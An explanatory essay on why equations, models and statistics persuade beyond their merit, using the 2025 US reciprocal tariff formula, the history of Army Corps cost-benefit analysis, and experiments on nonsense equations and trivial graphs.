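# When AI-produced equations, models and statistics persuade more than they should

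## What must a calculation have before it deserves trust?

Governments, companies and courts often act on calculations that most of the people affected cannot check. The equations, models, statistics, tables and precise figures offered to support a claim are its quantitative apparatus. People who cannot follow the apparatus still take its presence as a sign that someone competent did the work. That is often a fair guess, but it fails when a result only looks like others that somebody properly tested. The trust people give a result because of this resemblance is borrowed authority.

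Until recently, producing convincing equations, models or statistics took training and time. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces prose, code, mathematics and numerical judgements on request, can now produce them in seconds. Some of this output is correct and important mathematics, and people can check part of it with a proof assistant, software such as Lean that verifies every step of a formally written proof. Other output is much harder to assess. For example, an AI exposure score estimates, from 0 to 1, how far AI could do a work task, and an LLM often assigns the score. In both cases, the reader sees symbols and figures and has to decide how much to trust them.

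A case from American trade policy is a useful example because the mathematics is little more than division and economists publicly criticized it in detail within days.

### A tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs, which are taxes on imports, of between 10% and 50% on nearly every country. He called them "reciprocal": they were supposed to answer the barriers that each country puts in the way of American goods. The method appears in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, a short note from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the agency that handles trade negotiations for the president. The formula is:

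Δτ = (x − m) / (ε · φ · m)

Here Δτ (delta tau) is the change in the tariff rate on one country's goods, x is the value of US exports to that country, and m is the value of US imports from it. ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of imports with respect to import prices, meaning the percentage by which imports change when their price rises by 1%. φ (phi) is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that ends up in the price importers pay. It is 0 if foreign sellers cut their prices enough to absorb the whole tariff, and 1 if they don't cut them at all.

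The derivation takes three steps. A tariff of Δτ raises import prices by φ·Δτ. That price rise changes imports by ε·φ·Δτ·m, a negative amount, since people buy less when prices go up. Set the reduced imports equal to exports, solve for Δτ, and out comes the tariff that should bring trade with that country into balance. (USTR defined ε as negative and then gave its value as plain 4. The reader has to put the minus sign back, or every country with which the US runs a deficit gets a negative tariff.)

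USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so they cancel out of the formula, leaving the trade deficit divided by imports.

In 2024 the United States sold Vietnam $13.1 billion of goods and bought $136.6 billion, a deficit of $123.5 billion, according to the Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners*. *Trump's Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade*, by the Tax Foundation economist Alan Cole, gives more precise figures for the same trade. Dividing the deficit by imports (123,463.0 / 136,561.2) gives 90.4%. The White House chart showed 90% as the tariff Vietnam "charged" the United States and 46% as the American response. Half of 90.4 is 45.2, so the White House seems to have rounded up, as Cole noticed it did with some other rates.

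Two days after the announcement, the economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger found a mistake in the formula that does not depend on anyone's view of trade policy. They described it in *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), a post published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. USTR had justified its low φ of 0.25 with a study of the 2018 and 2019 tariffs by Alberto Cavallo and three co-authors, which found low pass-through to retail prices. But the formula requires the pass-through to import prices, which the same study found was almost complete, at 0.945. Replacing 0.25 with 0.945 raises the denominator from 1 to 3.78. Vietnam's rate then falls from 46% to 12.2%, no country's rate exceeds 14%, and most are at the 10% minimum that the administration had set for all countries.

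(The 12.2 matches the published 46 divided by 3.78. Starting again from the trade figures gives 12.0. The digit after the decimal point carries no information in either case.)

Brent Neiman, one of Cavallo's co-authors, agreed. In a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025), he wrote that he would have used about 95% and did not know where the 25% came from. Later work has moved the estimate a little, but it remains far above the official 25%. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, put pass-through to import prices at 80% for the 2018–19 tariffs and 94% for those of 2025, and the journal version has 92% for 2025.

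The White House did answer, through an official who would not be named. As AEI's *Trump’s Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) recounts, the official argued that shoppers choose between cars on retail prices, so retail pass-through was the right measure. The official added that an elasticity of 2 might have been more reasonable than 4, in which case the tariffs should have been twice as high. The argument about shoppers has some sense in it, but it does not fit USTR's own formula, which defines both ε and φ in terms of import prices. Multiplying a response to import prices by a change in retail prices gives a number with no clear meaning. The remark about elasticity is more interesting, because it invites anyone to try other values. For Vietnam they give:

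| Size of ε | φ | ε × φ | Tariff that balances trade | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 90.4% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 180.8% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 28.3% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 3.78 | 23.9% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 1.89 | 47.8% | 23.9% |

The last row combines the official's lower elasticity with the critics' pass-through. The resulting rate is about half the published one, so the "four times too high" verdict depends on keeping ε at 4.

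The formula also led to speculation that a chatbot had written it. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* reported that ChatGPT produced exactly this formula when asked for the best way to set a tariff that brings a trade balance to zero. Fortune (2025) reported that The Verge put similar questions to several chatbots and got largely similar answers. These results do not show that AI wrote the policy, because the questions already specified the goal, and anyone who wants a quick way to set a tariff that cancels a deficit will probably divide the deficit by imports.

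Reporting on the decision suggests that people chose the formula. According to The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025), Trump personally picked it, and it resembled a method that his trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term. A 2026 book by the New York Times reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, as described in Herald Business' *New York Times White House reporters publish 'Regime Change'*, also describes Trump working out the rates with Navarro.

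### From a number to a decision

A calculation must meet five conditions before it can support a decision, and failing any one of them can make it worthless. The inputs must be sound, the model must fit the question, and the computation must be correct. Whoever presents the result must state how uncertain it is, and the result must bear on the choice that someone faces.

Apart from the missing minus sign and the rounding, the tariff formula was computed correctly. Its trade figures were sound, since they were official statistics that anyone can look up, but the value it used for φ was bad.

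Most economists criticized the fit between the model and the question. This fit is called validity, the degree to which a calculation measures or predicts what its user thinks it does. The White House took the formula to measure foreign trade barriers, but no tariff, quota or regulation appears in it. Cole compares Singapore, which trades fairly freely, with Brazil, which makes much more use of tariffs. Both got 10% because the United States runs a surplus in goods with each.

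He also gives a toy example in which one country has spare sugar but needs wheat, another has spare wheat but needs lumber, and a third has spare lumber but needs sugar. Each buys from one neighbour and sells to the other, so every pair has a trade imbalance even though nobody has cheated.

Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Making America great again?*, prove a general version. In their model of world trade, every pair of countries is in balance only if no country has an overall deficit or surplus and all trade barriers are reciprocal. The United States has an overall deficit, so it must run deficits with some partners even if they treat its goods as it treats theirs. A bilateral deficit is therefore not useful evidence of whether barriers are reciprocal. In this model, the best tariff for the United States, if nobody retaliates, is a uniform 19% on all countries. One of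 the four economists, Ina Simonovska, had co-written a paper that USTR cited to support its value for ε.

Simple arithmetic reveals another problem, which is that the formula applies a rule for small changes to a very large one. With φ at 0.25, a 90.4% tariff raises the price of Vietnamese goods by 22.6%. Multiplying that by the elasticity of 4 gives a 90.4% fall in imports, as intended. But if the elasticity stays at 4 throughout, each further price rise reduces only what is left of the trade. Imports then fall by only about 56%, leaving a deficit of some $47 billion instead of the intended zero, even with the formula's own numbers.

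USTR wrote that estimates of ε vary, but it used a single value and gave no range for any country's rate. A sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs and assumptions to see how far its output moves, would have taken a few minutes. The table above is a small example, in which Vietnam's halved rate runs from 12% to 90%. A reader who saw that spread would treat "46%" quite differently. USTR also reported no model validation, in which people other than the builders test whether a model is fit for its stated use. Outsiders did that testing after the announcement.

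Finally, a calculation must be relevant to the choice it is used to justify. USTR's formula calculates the tariff that would balance trade with Vietnam. The White House presented the result as the tariff Vietnam charges, which is a different quantity, and then imposed half of it. The 46% rate that importers faced didn't match Vietnam's barriers, and it wouldn't balance trade either, since by USTR's own equation it would remove about $63 billion of imports and leave a deficit of about $61 billion.

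On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs, holding by six votes to three that the emergency-powers law Trump had relied on does not authorise tariffs at all, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*. The ruling concerned the president's powers, so it would have been the same even if φ had been perfect.

### The removal test

Decorative formalism is mathematics that could be removed or replaced without changing the conclusion or the support for it. We can test for it by deleting the mathematics and seeing whether either changes. Removing ε and φ from the tariff formula leaves every rate unchanged, so the two letters, their definitions and the studies cited for them had no effect on the result.

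That verdict holds only for the formula as published. The letters are in the right places, and the derivation needs them. With φ at 0.945, deleting them would have nearly quadrupled Vietnam's rate. They had no effect in the published version because of the pair of values assigned to them, so the test applies only to a particular calculation with its particular numbers, not to a type of formula in general.

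Even the plain ratio of the deficit to imports assumes that each percentage point of tariff cuts imports by 1%. The Greek letters made that assumption explicit, with values and a citation, which is how Corinth and Veuger could catch it. If the White House had published only the ratio, critics could still have objected that deficits are not barriers, but they would have had no φ to check. This is a reason to want authors to show their working even when it adds nothing to the conclusion, since it can still help critics challenge that conclusion.

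It is easy to confuse decorative formalism with three other faults, and each needs a different check.

Wrong arithmetic means that the result does not follow from the inputs. Anyone who redoes the sums will find it.

Invented data will pass that check because the sums are still correct, so somebody also has to trace each figure to its source. The figures for Vietnam's imports and exports can be traced to the Census Bureau. The figure of 0.25 can be traced only to a sentence about retail prices, and a co-author of the cited study could not trace it further. A reader therefore has no grounds for relying on it, though this does not prove that anyone made it up.

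The third fault, using a sound model for the wrong question, is harder to spot because every part of the work may be good. Cavallo and his co-authors did find low pass-through at the retailers they studied, but the finding belonged in a different formula, because USTR's requires pass-through to import prices. More recently, Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase passed through to consumer prices, measured relative to less-exposed goods. That is almost exactly USTR's 0.25, but the match doesn't show that USTR was right, because the estimate is for consumer prices rather than import prices.

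In all three cases the mathematics contributes to the result, and correcting the error may change the answer, whereas decorative mathematics has nothing to correct. Deleting parts of a calculation is the easiest way for a reviewer to find out which ones support the conclusion, though there are other ways.

### Relying on a calculation one cannot check

Most people cannot do any of this for most of the calculations that affect them, and it would be odd to ask them to. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if I have good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, then I have good reason to believe it too, even though I never see the evidence and might not understand it. Experts also rely on each other in this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all the evidence for its result. He concluded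 that a rational person will sometimes defer to others instead of thinking a question through alone, because deferring gives a better chance of being right.

The argument holds only if the expert has the good reasons, and has them for this particular claim. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the tariff formula on television by saying that the two agencies behind it "have huge staffs of economists who study this". They do, but The Washington Post reported that agency staff helped prepare a menu of options, many of them more sophisticated than the one Trump chose. Lutnick was using the economists' authority to defend the formula, though much of their work had gone into other calculations.

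*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use when experts disagree: the arguments each side offers, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts (credentials included), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

Goldman was cautious about most of the ways a novice might decide which experts to trust. A novice usually cannot judge the premises of a technical argument, though she may notice that one side keeps answering objections and the other does not. Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are to some degree independent. A follower who would repeat whatever his teacher believed, true or false, adds nothing to the teacher's word. Similarly, four chatbots that agree on a tariff formula are not four independent sources, because they learned from much the same text. Goldman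 put most hope in track records, because claims that only specialists can assess today may later become ones that anyone can assess. For example, few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can look up at the predicted time and check.

Goldman's list works rather well on the tariff dispute and requires no algebra. Neiman, a co-author of the study that USTR cited, said publicly and under his own name that USTR had misused it. The defence came four days later, from someone anonymous. It is fair to ask whether Neiman was biased, since he had served in the previous administration's Treasury and openly opposed the policy. But his central claim was about what his own paper found, which anyone can check by reading it. The formula also had no track record to examine.

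Despite all this, the best evidence favours numbers over judgement. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 16 to 20 studies, depending on how one counts, that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules. They forecast outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime. In all but one of the studies, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better.

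Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An "improper" model uses weights that have not been fitted to the data. One way to build one is to put every measure on the same scale and add them up. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to a graduate programme had a correlation of 0.19 with how the faculty later rated the same students, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An equally weighted sum of three items from the application file had a correlation of 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at picking out what matters but bad at combining it consistently. A formula at least gives the same answer every time it is applied to the same file.

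Dawes's result is a kind of removal test. When equal weights replace the carefully optimised ones, the predictions hardly get worse and may even improve on new cases. The predictions still depend on choosing the measures and adding them up, but the optimised weights, which are the sophisticated part, often don't matter.

A fixed rule can deserve more trust than an expert. Trust in fixed rules of calculation, rather than in an expert's judgement, is called mechanical objectivity. It was justified for the kinds of prediction that Meehl and Dawes studied, because researchers had tested the rules on many similar cases and recorded how often the predictions came true. Meehl still allowed for exceptions. Even if a rule predicts quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it.

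Many official calculations never get a score of that kind. A cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's gains and losses in money terms, may concern a single dam, and one dam can't show how often such an analysis is right. The tariff formula was as simple as anything Dawes recommended. Its fault was that nobody had checked it against a single outcome before using it to set tariffs on a country's exports.

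## Why did public bodies come to rely on calculation?

Governments began using calculations long before anyone could show that the calculations predicted well. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), a study of accountants, actuaries and public engineers, the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt fixed rules of calculation when other people distrust their judgement, because rules look impersonal and officials can defend them to strangers.

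The argument starts with small, close groups, whose members can settle technical questions by judgement because each knows whose judgement to trust. An official who has to justify a decision to outsiders can't rely on that trust. If those outsiders also have power, as a rival agency or a court does, they can treat any use of discretion as favouritism. By following a rule fixed in advance, the official gives up discretion but can defend the decision against that charge. Ideally, as Florin and Porter discuss in *The Greatest Number*, an interview about the book, any two experts who applied the rule would get the same result.

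*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) uses income tax as an example. Nobody has found a formula for how much each person should justly pay. Expert inspectors who were free to use their own judgment might do better than the tax code. But taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power, so countries put up with many volumes of rules.

People can accept such rules without believing they are accurate. Mechanical objectivity protects against favouritism by officials, but not against a rule that measures the wrong thing, as the tariff formula did.

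Porter also concludes that strict reliance on rules is usually a sign of a weak profession. Economists may work close to political decisions as long as everyone assumes they are only following the method, which he calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence".

### Who could refuse the rules

In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament considered whether life insurers should publish accounts in a standard form, so that outsiders could tell a sound company from a bad one. Leading actuaries answered that no formula could make that distinction, because judging an insurer took experience. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) reproduces a passage, quoted by Porter, that describes setting premiums as "a practical point" that needs "a sound opinion". The actuaries largely kept their discretion.

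American accountants made much the same case in the 1920s and 1930s, and lost. In 1941 one of them, Walter Wilcox, was still arguing that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without uniform accounts. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, from dictating everything.

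The actuaries and the accountants both argued that figures mislead without expert interpretation, so the quality of the argument can't explain why only the actuaries won. Porter attributes their success to a social standing that the accountants lacked. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two cases also differ in country and century, and American regulators were acting after a stock-market crash.

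The French case is better evidence that mathematics alone doesn't produce reliance on rules. The engineers of the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the state body for roads and bridges, knew far more mathematics than most officials anywhere. One of them, Jules Dupuit, proposed in 1844 to measure the usefulness of a bridge or canal by the most that each user would pay for it. Poinsot's *Jules Dupuit (1804–1866)* traces cost-benefit analysis to these engineers' debates. Yet they did not bind themselves to a uniform test. They were a secure elite and settled projects largely among themselves. *Obvious Decisions* (2007), a study of their assembly around 1800, describes a dispute over the Saint-Quentin canal in which the members disagreed even about the use of voting.

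### The Army engineers before 1936

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds harbours, levees and dams as well as serving the military. In 1902 Congress created a board of five of its officers to review the proposals of local engineers. Theodore Burton, the congressman whose idea it was, complained that each engineer had his own standard, so one might recommend a $100,000 improvement while a more cautious colleague rejected a $25,000 one that would do more good.

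The board's first review was of a proposal for a channel through Wrangell Narrows in Alaska, which it received on 5 August 1902. A week later it recommended a survey. *A History of the Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors* (Waugh and Hourigan, 1980) recounts that the officers relied on the opinion of experienced navigators without visiting the site, and put no money value on the benefits.

Congressmen soon attacked this sort of judgement. In 1907, after the board had rejected a $30 million waterway from St. Louis to New Orleans, one congressman read out the names of the board's five members in the House and asked whether each knew more about trade than some prominent businessman. Another, Harry Rainey, said that army officers had probably never made a dollar in a commercial transaction.

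Such attacks did not yet produce a standard method. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Porter's chapter on the Corps, people early in the century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. The Corps began to standardise its routine economic procedures in the 1920s, as its budgets grew. In 1927 Congress told it to study the country's major river basins, and it produced many "308 reports", named after the House document that ordered them. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, describes in *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) how these reports used some estimates of benefits and costs to discipline a growing programme.

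By 1935 Congress had 1,600 finished reports and a flood-control bill based on them. During floor debate, members added projects that the Corps had never considered, and the resulting dispute defeated the bill, according to an article from the Cato Institute. The next year Congress tried to limit its own discretion. Under the *Flood Control Act, 1936*, the federal government should take part in flood control only if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs, and if floods would otherwise harm people's lives and social security.

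The phrase about "whomsoever" let the Corps add up gains to anyone, so a project could pass even if one county took the benefits and taxpayers elsewhere paid. The clause did not specify how to measure a benefit, and the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps had little reason to ask, because their members wanted projects for their own districts.

### Railways, utilities and a rival agency

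Electricity companies objected to public dams that generated power, and railways objected to canals that competed for freight. Around 1940, both were sending representatives to congressional hearings that had previously been friendly. They made the Army Corps of Engineers explain how it sampled traffic, how it forecast freight, how much shippers would save over other transport and what interest rate it assumed. The utilities pointed out that the Corps's power estimates ignored changes in demand over the day. The opponents won few of these disputes, Porter writes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

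Other government agencies were even more dangerous opponents for the Army Corps of Engineers, because they had their own calculations. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states, both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive assigned the dam to the Corps if its main benefit was flood control and to the Bureau if it was irrigation. Each agency used its own method, and their results contradicted each other. President Roosevelt supported the Bureau and Congress supported the Corps, which eventually built the dam. The open political fight lasted more than a decade.

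Even in 1950 the agencies' methods differed enough to reverse a verdict. When benefits varied over time, each agency used an interest rate to convert them into a level yearly figure. The Department of Agriculture generally used 2%, the Bureau 2.5% and the Corps 4 to 5%. A higher rate gives less weight to later benefits. Suppose a project yields nothing for ten years and then $1 million a year for forty, and its costs come to $650,000 a year:

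| Agency | Interest rate | Level yearly benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 2% | $714,000 | 1.10 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 2.5% | $691,000 | 1.06 |
| Corps (low end) | 4% | $622,000 | 0.96 |
| Corps (high end) | 5% | $577,000 | 0.89 |

The project passes at two agencies and fails at the third, though all three have the same facts and do the sums correctly. The choice of prices had the opposite effect. The Corps valued benefits at current prices, while the Bureau used its forecast of average prices over a project's life, which in 1950 meant the lower prices of 1939 to 1944. Nobody could tell from the final ratios which agency was more generous.

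In 1946 a committee of the agencies set up a group to sort this out. The group spent its first years documenting each agency's methods, making detailed statements of them available for the first time. Its proposals appeared as the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), which water planners came to call the Green Book.

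The Green Book's central rule was to maximise the amount by which benefits exceed costs. This can favour a different project from the one with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. A $1 million dam that brings in $3 million has a ratio of 3, and a $10 million dam that brings in $15 million has a ratio of only 1.5, but the larger dam leaves the country $5 million better off instead of $2 million. Planners also had to justify each separable part of a project by its own benefits, so they could not use a dam's benefits to justify a useless extension. The project also had to cost less than any alternative it would displace that did the same job.

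The agencies agreed only to consider these rules. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending for the president, issued its own in 1952. Negotiation had not produced uniform methods, so the agencies increasingly turned to academic economists to justify their makeshift techniques by economic principles. According to Porter, this is how cost-benefit analysis, which engineers had practised for decades, became a branch of economics.

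Some of the discipline came from supporters of waterways like Burton, who wanted uniform standards because Congress had over $300 million of proposed work to choose from. The idea that a public project should bring in more than it costs was already centuries old, and dividing benefits by costs is simple. But the Corps also had to spell out its assumptions, mainly because people who stood to lose money or territory kept asking for them.

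### What the rules prevented

The best defence of the system is how often the Corps turned projects down. By September 1979 its review board had reported favourably on 3,737 projects and unfavourably on 4,715, a rejection rate of 56%. Zerbe (2007), in *Introduction to Benefit–Cost Volume*, argues that Porter's own history shows the Corps was highly successful in reducing wasteful spending.

The rate was lower in some periods. The board acted on 339 reports from 1966 to 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Review Procedures for Water Resources Project Planning* (2002). It rejected 141 (42%), sent 29 back for more study and approved 169, 35 of them with significant changes to the recommendations.

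It is hard to know how much of this to credit to calculation. In little more than its first year, decades before the 1936 test, the board rejected at least 14 projects that local engineers had favoured. Those refusals owed more to review by a second group of engineers, from outside the district that wanted the project, than to calculation. Congress also did not always follow the board. In 1945 the board found the navigation part of the Arkansas River scheme uneconomic, but the head of the Corps submitted a contrary opinion and Congress followed him.

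Still, a rule gives an honest official grounds to refuse a powerful person who wants a favour. Porter, who is not enthusiastic about rigid rules, makes this case to Florin using welfare as an example. If a few officials decide who gets help by their own sense of need, they may respond to the suffering of people near them and overlook everyone else. This can happen without any ill will, and it is worst for people the officials see as different.

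### Prices for fishing and signatures on accounts

A benefit-cost ratio requires a common unit for things as different as a lost fishing trip and a ton of concrete. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the term "commensuration" for turning different qualities into quantities on one scale. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), they argue that commensuration changes what people notice and debate, as well as how they measure it.

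The National Research Council describes how analysts can value fishing without a local study. Suppose a project would end fishing in a Louisiana estuary. An analyst may borrow a figure from a study in Texas, say $25 per angler per day, and multiply it by the number of days lost. For 10,000 days, that gives $250,000. The Corps's published values for a day's recreation in 2002 ranged from $2.90 to $34.41, depending on the type and quality of the experience, so the same 10,000 days could be valued at anywhere from $29,000 to $344,100.

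If analysts refuse to price the fishing, the ratio treats it as worth nothing. Economists also reply that the dollars only stand for the other things people would give up to keep the fishing. This reply is weaker for things that people will not trade. Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects that the method puts on one scale things that nobody has experience of comparing in this way. Espeland studied such a case in Arizona, where the proposed Orme Dam would have flooded the land of the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell. The Yavapai refused to sell at any price because they regarded the land as part of who they were. Assigning the land a higher cost would have misrepresented their objection. The government dropped the dam in 1981.

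An audit can reassure people about something the auditor never examined. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly inspect an organisation's records and control systems instead of its work. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors can inspect. Power calls the results rituals of verification, which reassure outsiders but often reveal little about how well the organisation performs.

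American shareholders regularly receive audited company accounts that very few of them can read, and Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. Auditors seldom add a frank opinion of the company's health, partly because they could be sued if a favourable one proved wrong. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor sued the auditors of a British electronics firm, alleging that the accounts showed a £1.3 million profit when they should have shown a loss. Britain's highest court held that auditors owed no duty of care to people who relied on audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. An investor who treats an auditor's signature as a judgement on whether the shares are worth buying gives it more authority than it has.

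### When outsiders had reason to trust the numbers

Four conditions gave outsiders reason to trust official numbers in these cases, and the Corps met them only in part. One was that the rules for calculating the numbers were public. Until the agencies wrote down the interest rates and price levels they used, Congress could learn almost nothing about two projects by comparing a benefit-cost ratio of 1.1 from one agency with a ratio of 0.9 from another.

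Naming the authors also mattered. The Green Book lists its five subcommittee members and ten staff, with their offices, so a critic knew whom to question. The congressman who read out the board members' names in 1907 was unfair to them, but he could identify who had made the decision.

Opponents also had to be able to redo the calculations, which took money and skill that railways and rival agencies had and most citizens lacked. (AI makes figures easier to check as well as to produce.) A later dispute over dams on the Chehalis River in Washington state shows how much checking can matter. In 1944 the Corps found that dams there would cost 153% of their benefits. In 2009 a study for a local flood authority put the benefits of two dams at about twice their costs. A careful reader of the report could see that it counted a $300 million credit for not having to raise a highway, which the state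 might never have raised anyway. Without the credit, according to the Cato Institute article, the dams would have failed the cost-benefit test.

Consequences for error were the weakest of the four safeguards. An agency that lost the argument over its figures could lose a dam, as both sides on the Kings River understood. But the 1936 test applied to estimates made before construction and did not require anyone to compare the forecast benefits with what the finished project delivered. Some later Corps studies proved faulty even with the other safeguards in place.

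## Do equations and statistics persuade people when they add nothing?

Psychologists test whether equations and statistics persuade people by showing one group a claim with them and another group the same claim without them, then measuring how much each group believes it. Historians can document officials defending dams with benefit-cost ratios, but they can't say how many minds the ratios changed, because no committee considered the same dam both with and without one.

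Readers should believe a claim more after seeing a table that contains good evidence, so a gap between the groups does not by itself show that anyone was too easily persuaded. The experimenter has to show that belief rose more than the added material warranted, and for most material nobody knows how much is warranted. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding a meaningless equation. It gives readers no reason to change their minds, so any rise in belief is too much.

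### A nonsense equation

The cleanest test of this kind is *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that some authors there used mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. He paid 200 Americans 50 cents each through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research.

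Each participant read the abstracts of two respected papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, off Australia, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers. To one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, he had added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with this equation:

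TPP = T0 − f·T0·df² − f·TP·df

He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

The design also deals with the fact that one abstract may simply be better. Call the ordinary ratings F and J, and let e be whatever the equation adds. Half the participants give a difference of (F + e) − J and the other half (J + e) − F. Averaging the two leaves e. The results by field were as follows, with rough 95% intervals worked out from the published means and standard deviations:

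| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The overall gain is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it comes from people outside mathematics, science and technology. The paper's abstract lists medicine among the fields where the effect was absent, but the experiment included only 16 medical graduates, so it had little chance of detecting a gain of less than about 11 points among them. They may be unaffected, or as affected as sociologists.

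The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics is the obvious explanation for the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test it directly, and people who choose physics may differ from people who choose education in other ways.

The added sentence also told readers that the researchers had developed a model, which someone who could not follow the equation might reasonably have taken as a sign of extra work. No group saw an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the symbols. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

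Older work on neuroscience explanations found a similar split between experts and non-experts. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the original 2008 experiment, in which Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without superfluous neuroscience. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

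### Graphs and a chemical formula

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University found much larger effects in *Blinded with Science* (2014), which tested whether trivial graphs and formulas make a drug seem more effective. In the first study, according to The Journalist's Resource, 61 people from Mechanical Turk read about a drug that supposedly strengthened the immune response. Some also saw a graph that added nothing to the text. According to Cornell's press release, carried by Newswise, 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed in the drug, against 67.7% of the rest. Those percentages fit 28 people out of 29 and 21 out of 31, so nine more believers in the second group would have closed the gap.

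In another study, half of the 57 participants saw the chemical formula of the drug's active ingredient (Medical Xpress, 2014). Those who saw it expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while the others expected 3.8 (Lab Online, *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*). This is a cleaner test than the graph, because a layperson can't work out from a chemical formula how long a drug lasts.

A chart that only repeats the text might still help people grasp how well a drug works, which would justify some of the extra belief. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) examined this in four replications with 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably by very little.

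The *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists Dragicevic and Jansen's work as the only attempt to repeat the study, and records it as a failed replication. Their summary covers charts but not the chemical formula, so the evidence for the formula's effect still comes from 57 people.

Wansink's wider record is another reason for caution. By late 2018, journals had retracted 13 of his papers and corrected 15, according to The Conversation, which notes that a retraction does not prove a finding false. *Blinded with Science* had not been retracted when Discover published *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018), and there seems to have been no retraction notice since. The failed replication matters more than Wansink's record because it tested this specific claim on ten times as many people as the first study.

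Experiments with other uninformative pictures have had mixed results. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reviews several of them. In one series, people were more likely to accept a trivia statement about macadamia nuts if a photograph of the nuts appeared beside it, and other researchers have replicated that effect several times. Brain images once seemed to make scientific reasoning more convincing, but a large replication found little or no effect.

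### When equations put readers off

Equations don't seem to impress everyone, at least in biology. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and how often other scientists had cited each paper by 2011. Each additional equation per page of main text went with 28% fewer citations. At that rate, a paper with two equations per page would get about half as many citations as a similar paper with none.

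Non-theoretical biology papers cited an article 35% less for each extra equation per page, while theoretical papers showed no such drop. "Non-theoretical" here means that the word "model" did not appear in the paper's title or abstract, which is a rough sign. Equations in an appendix did not affect citations from either group, which suggests that readers mind having to get past the mathematics more than they mind its being there.

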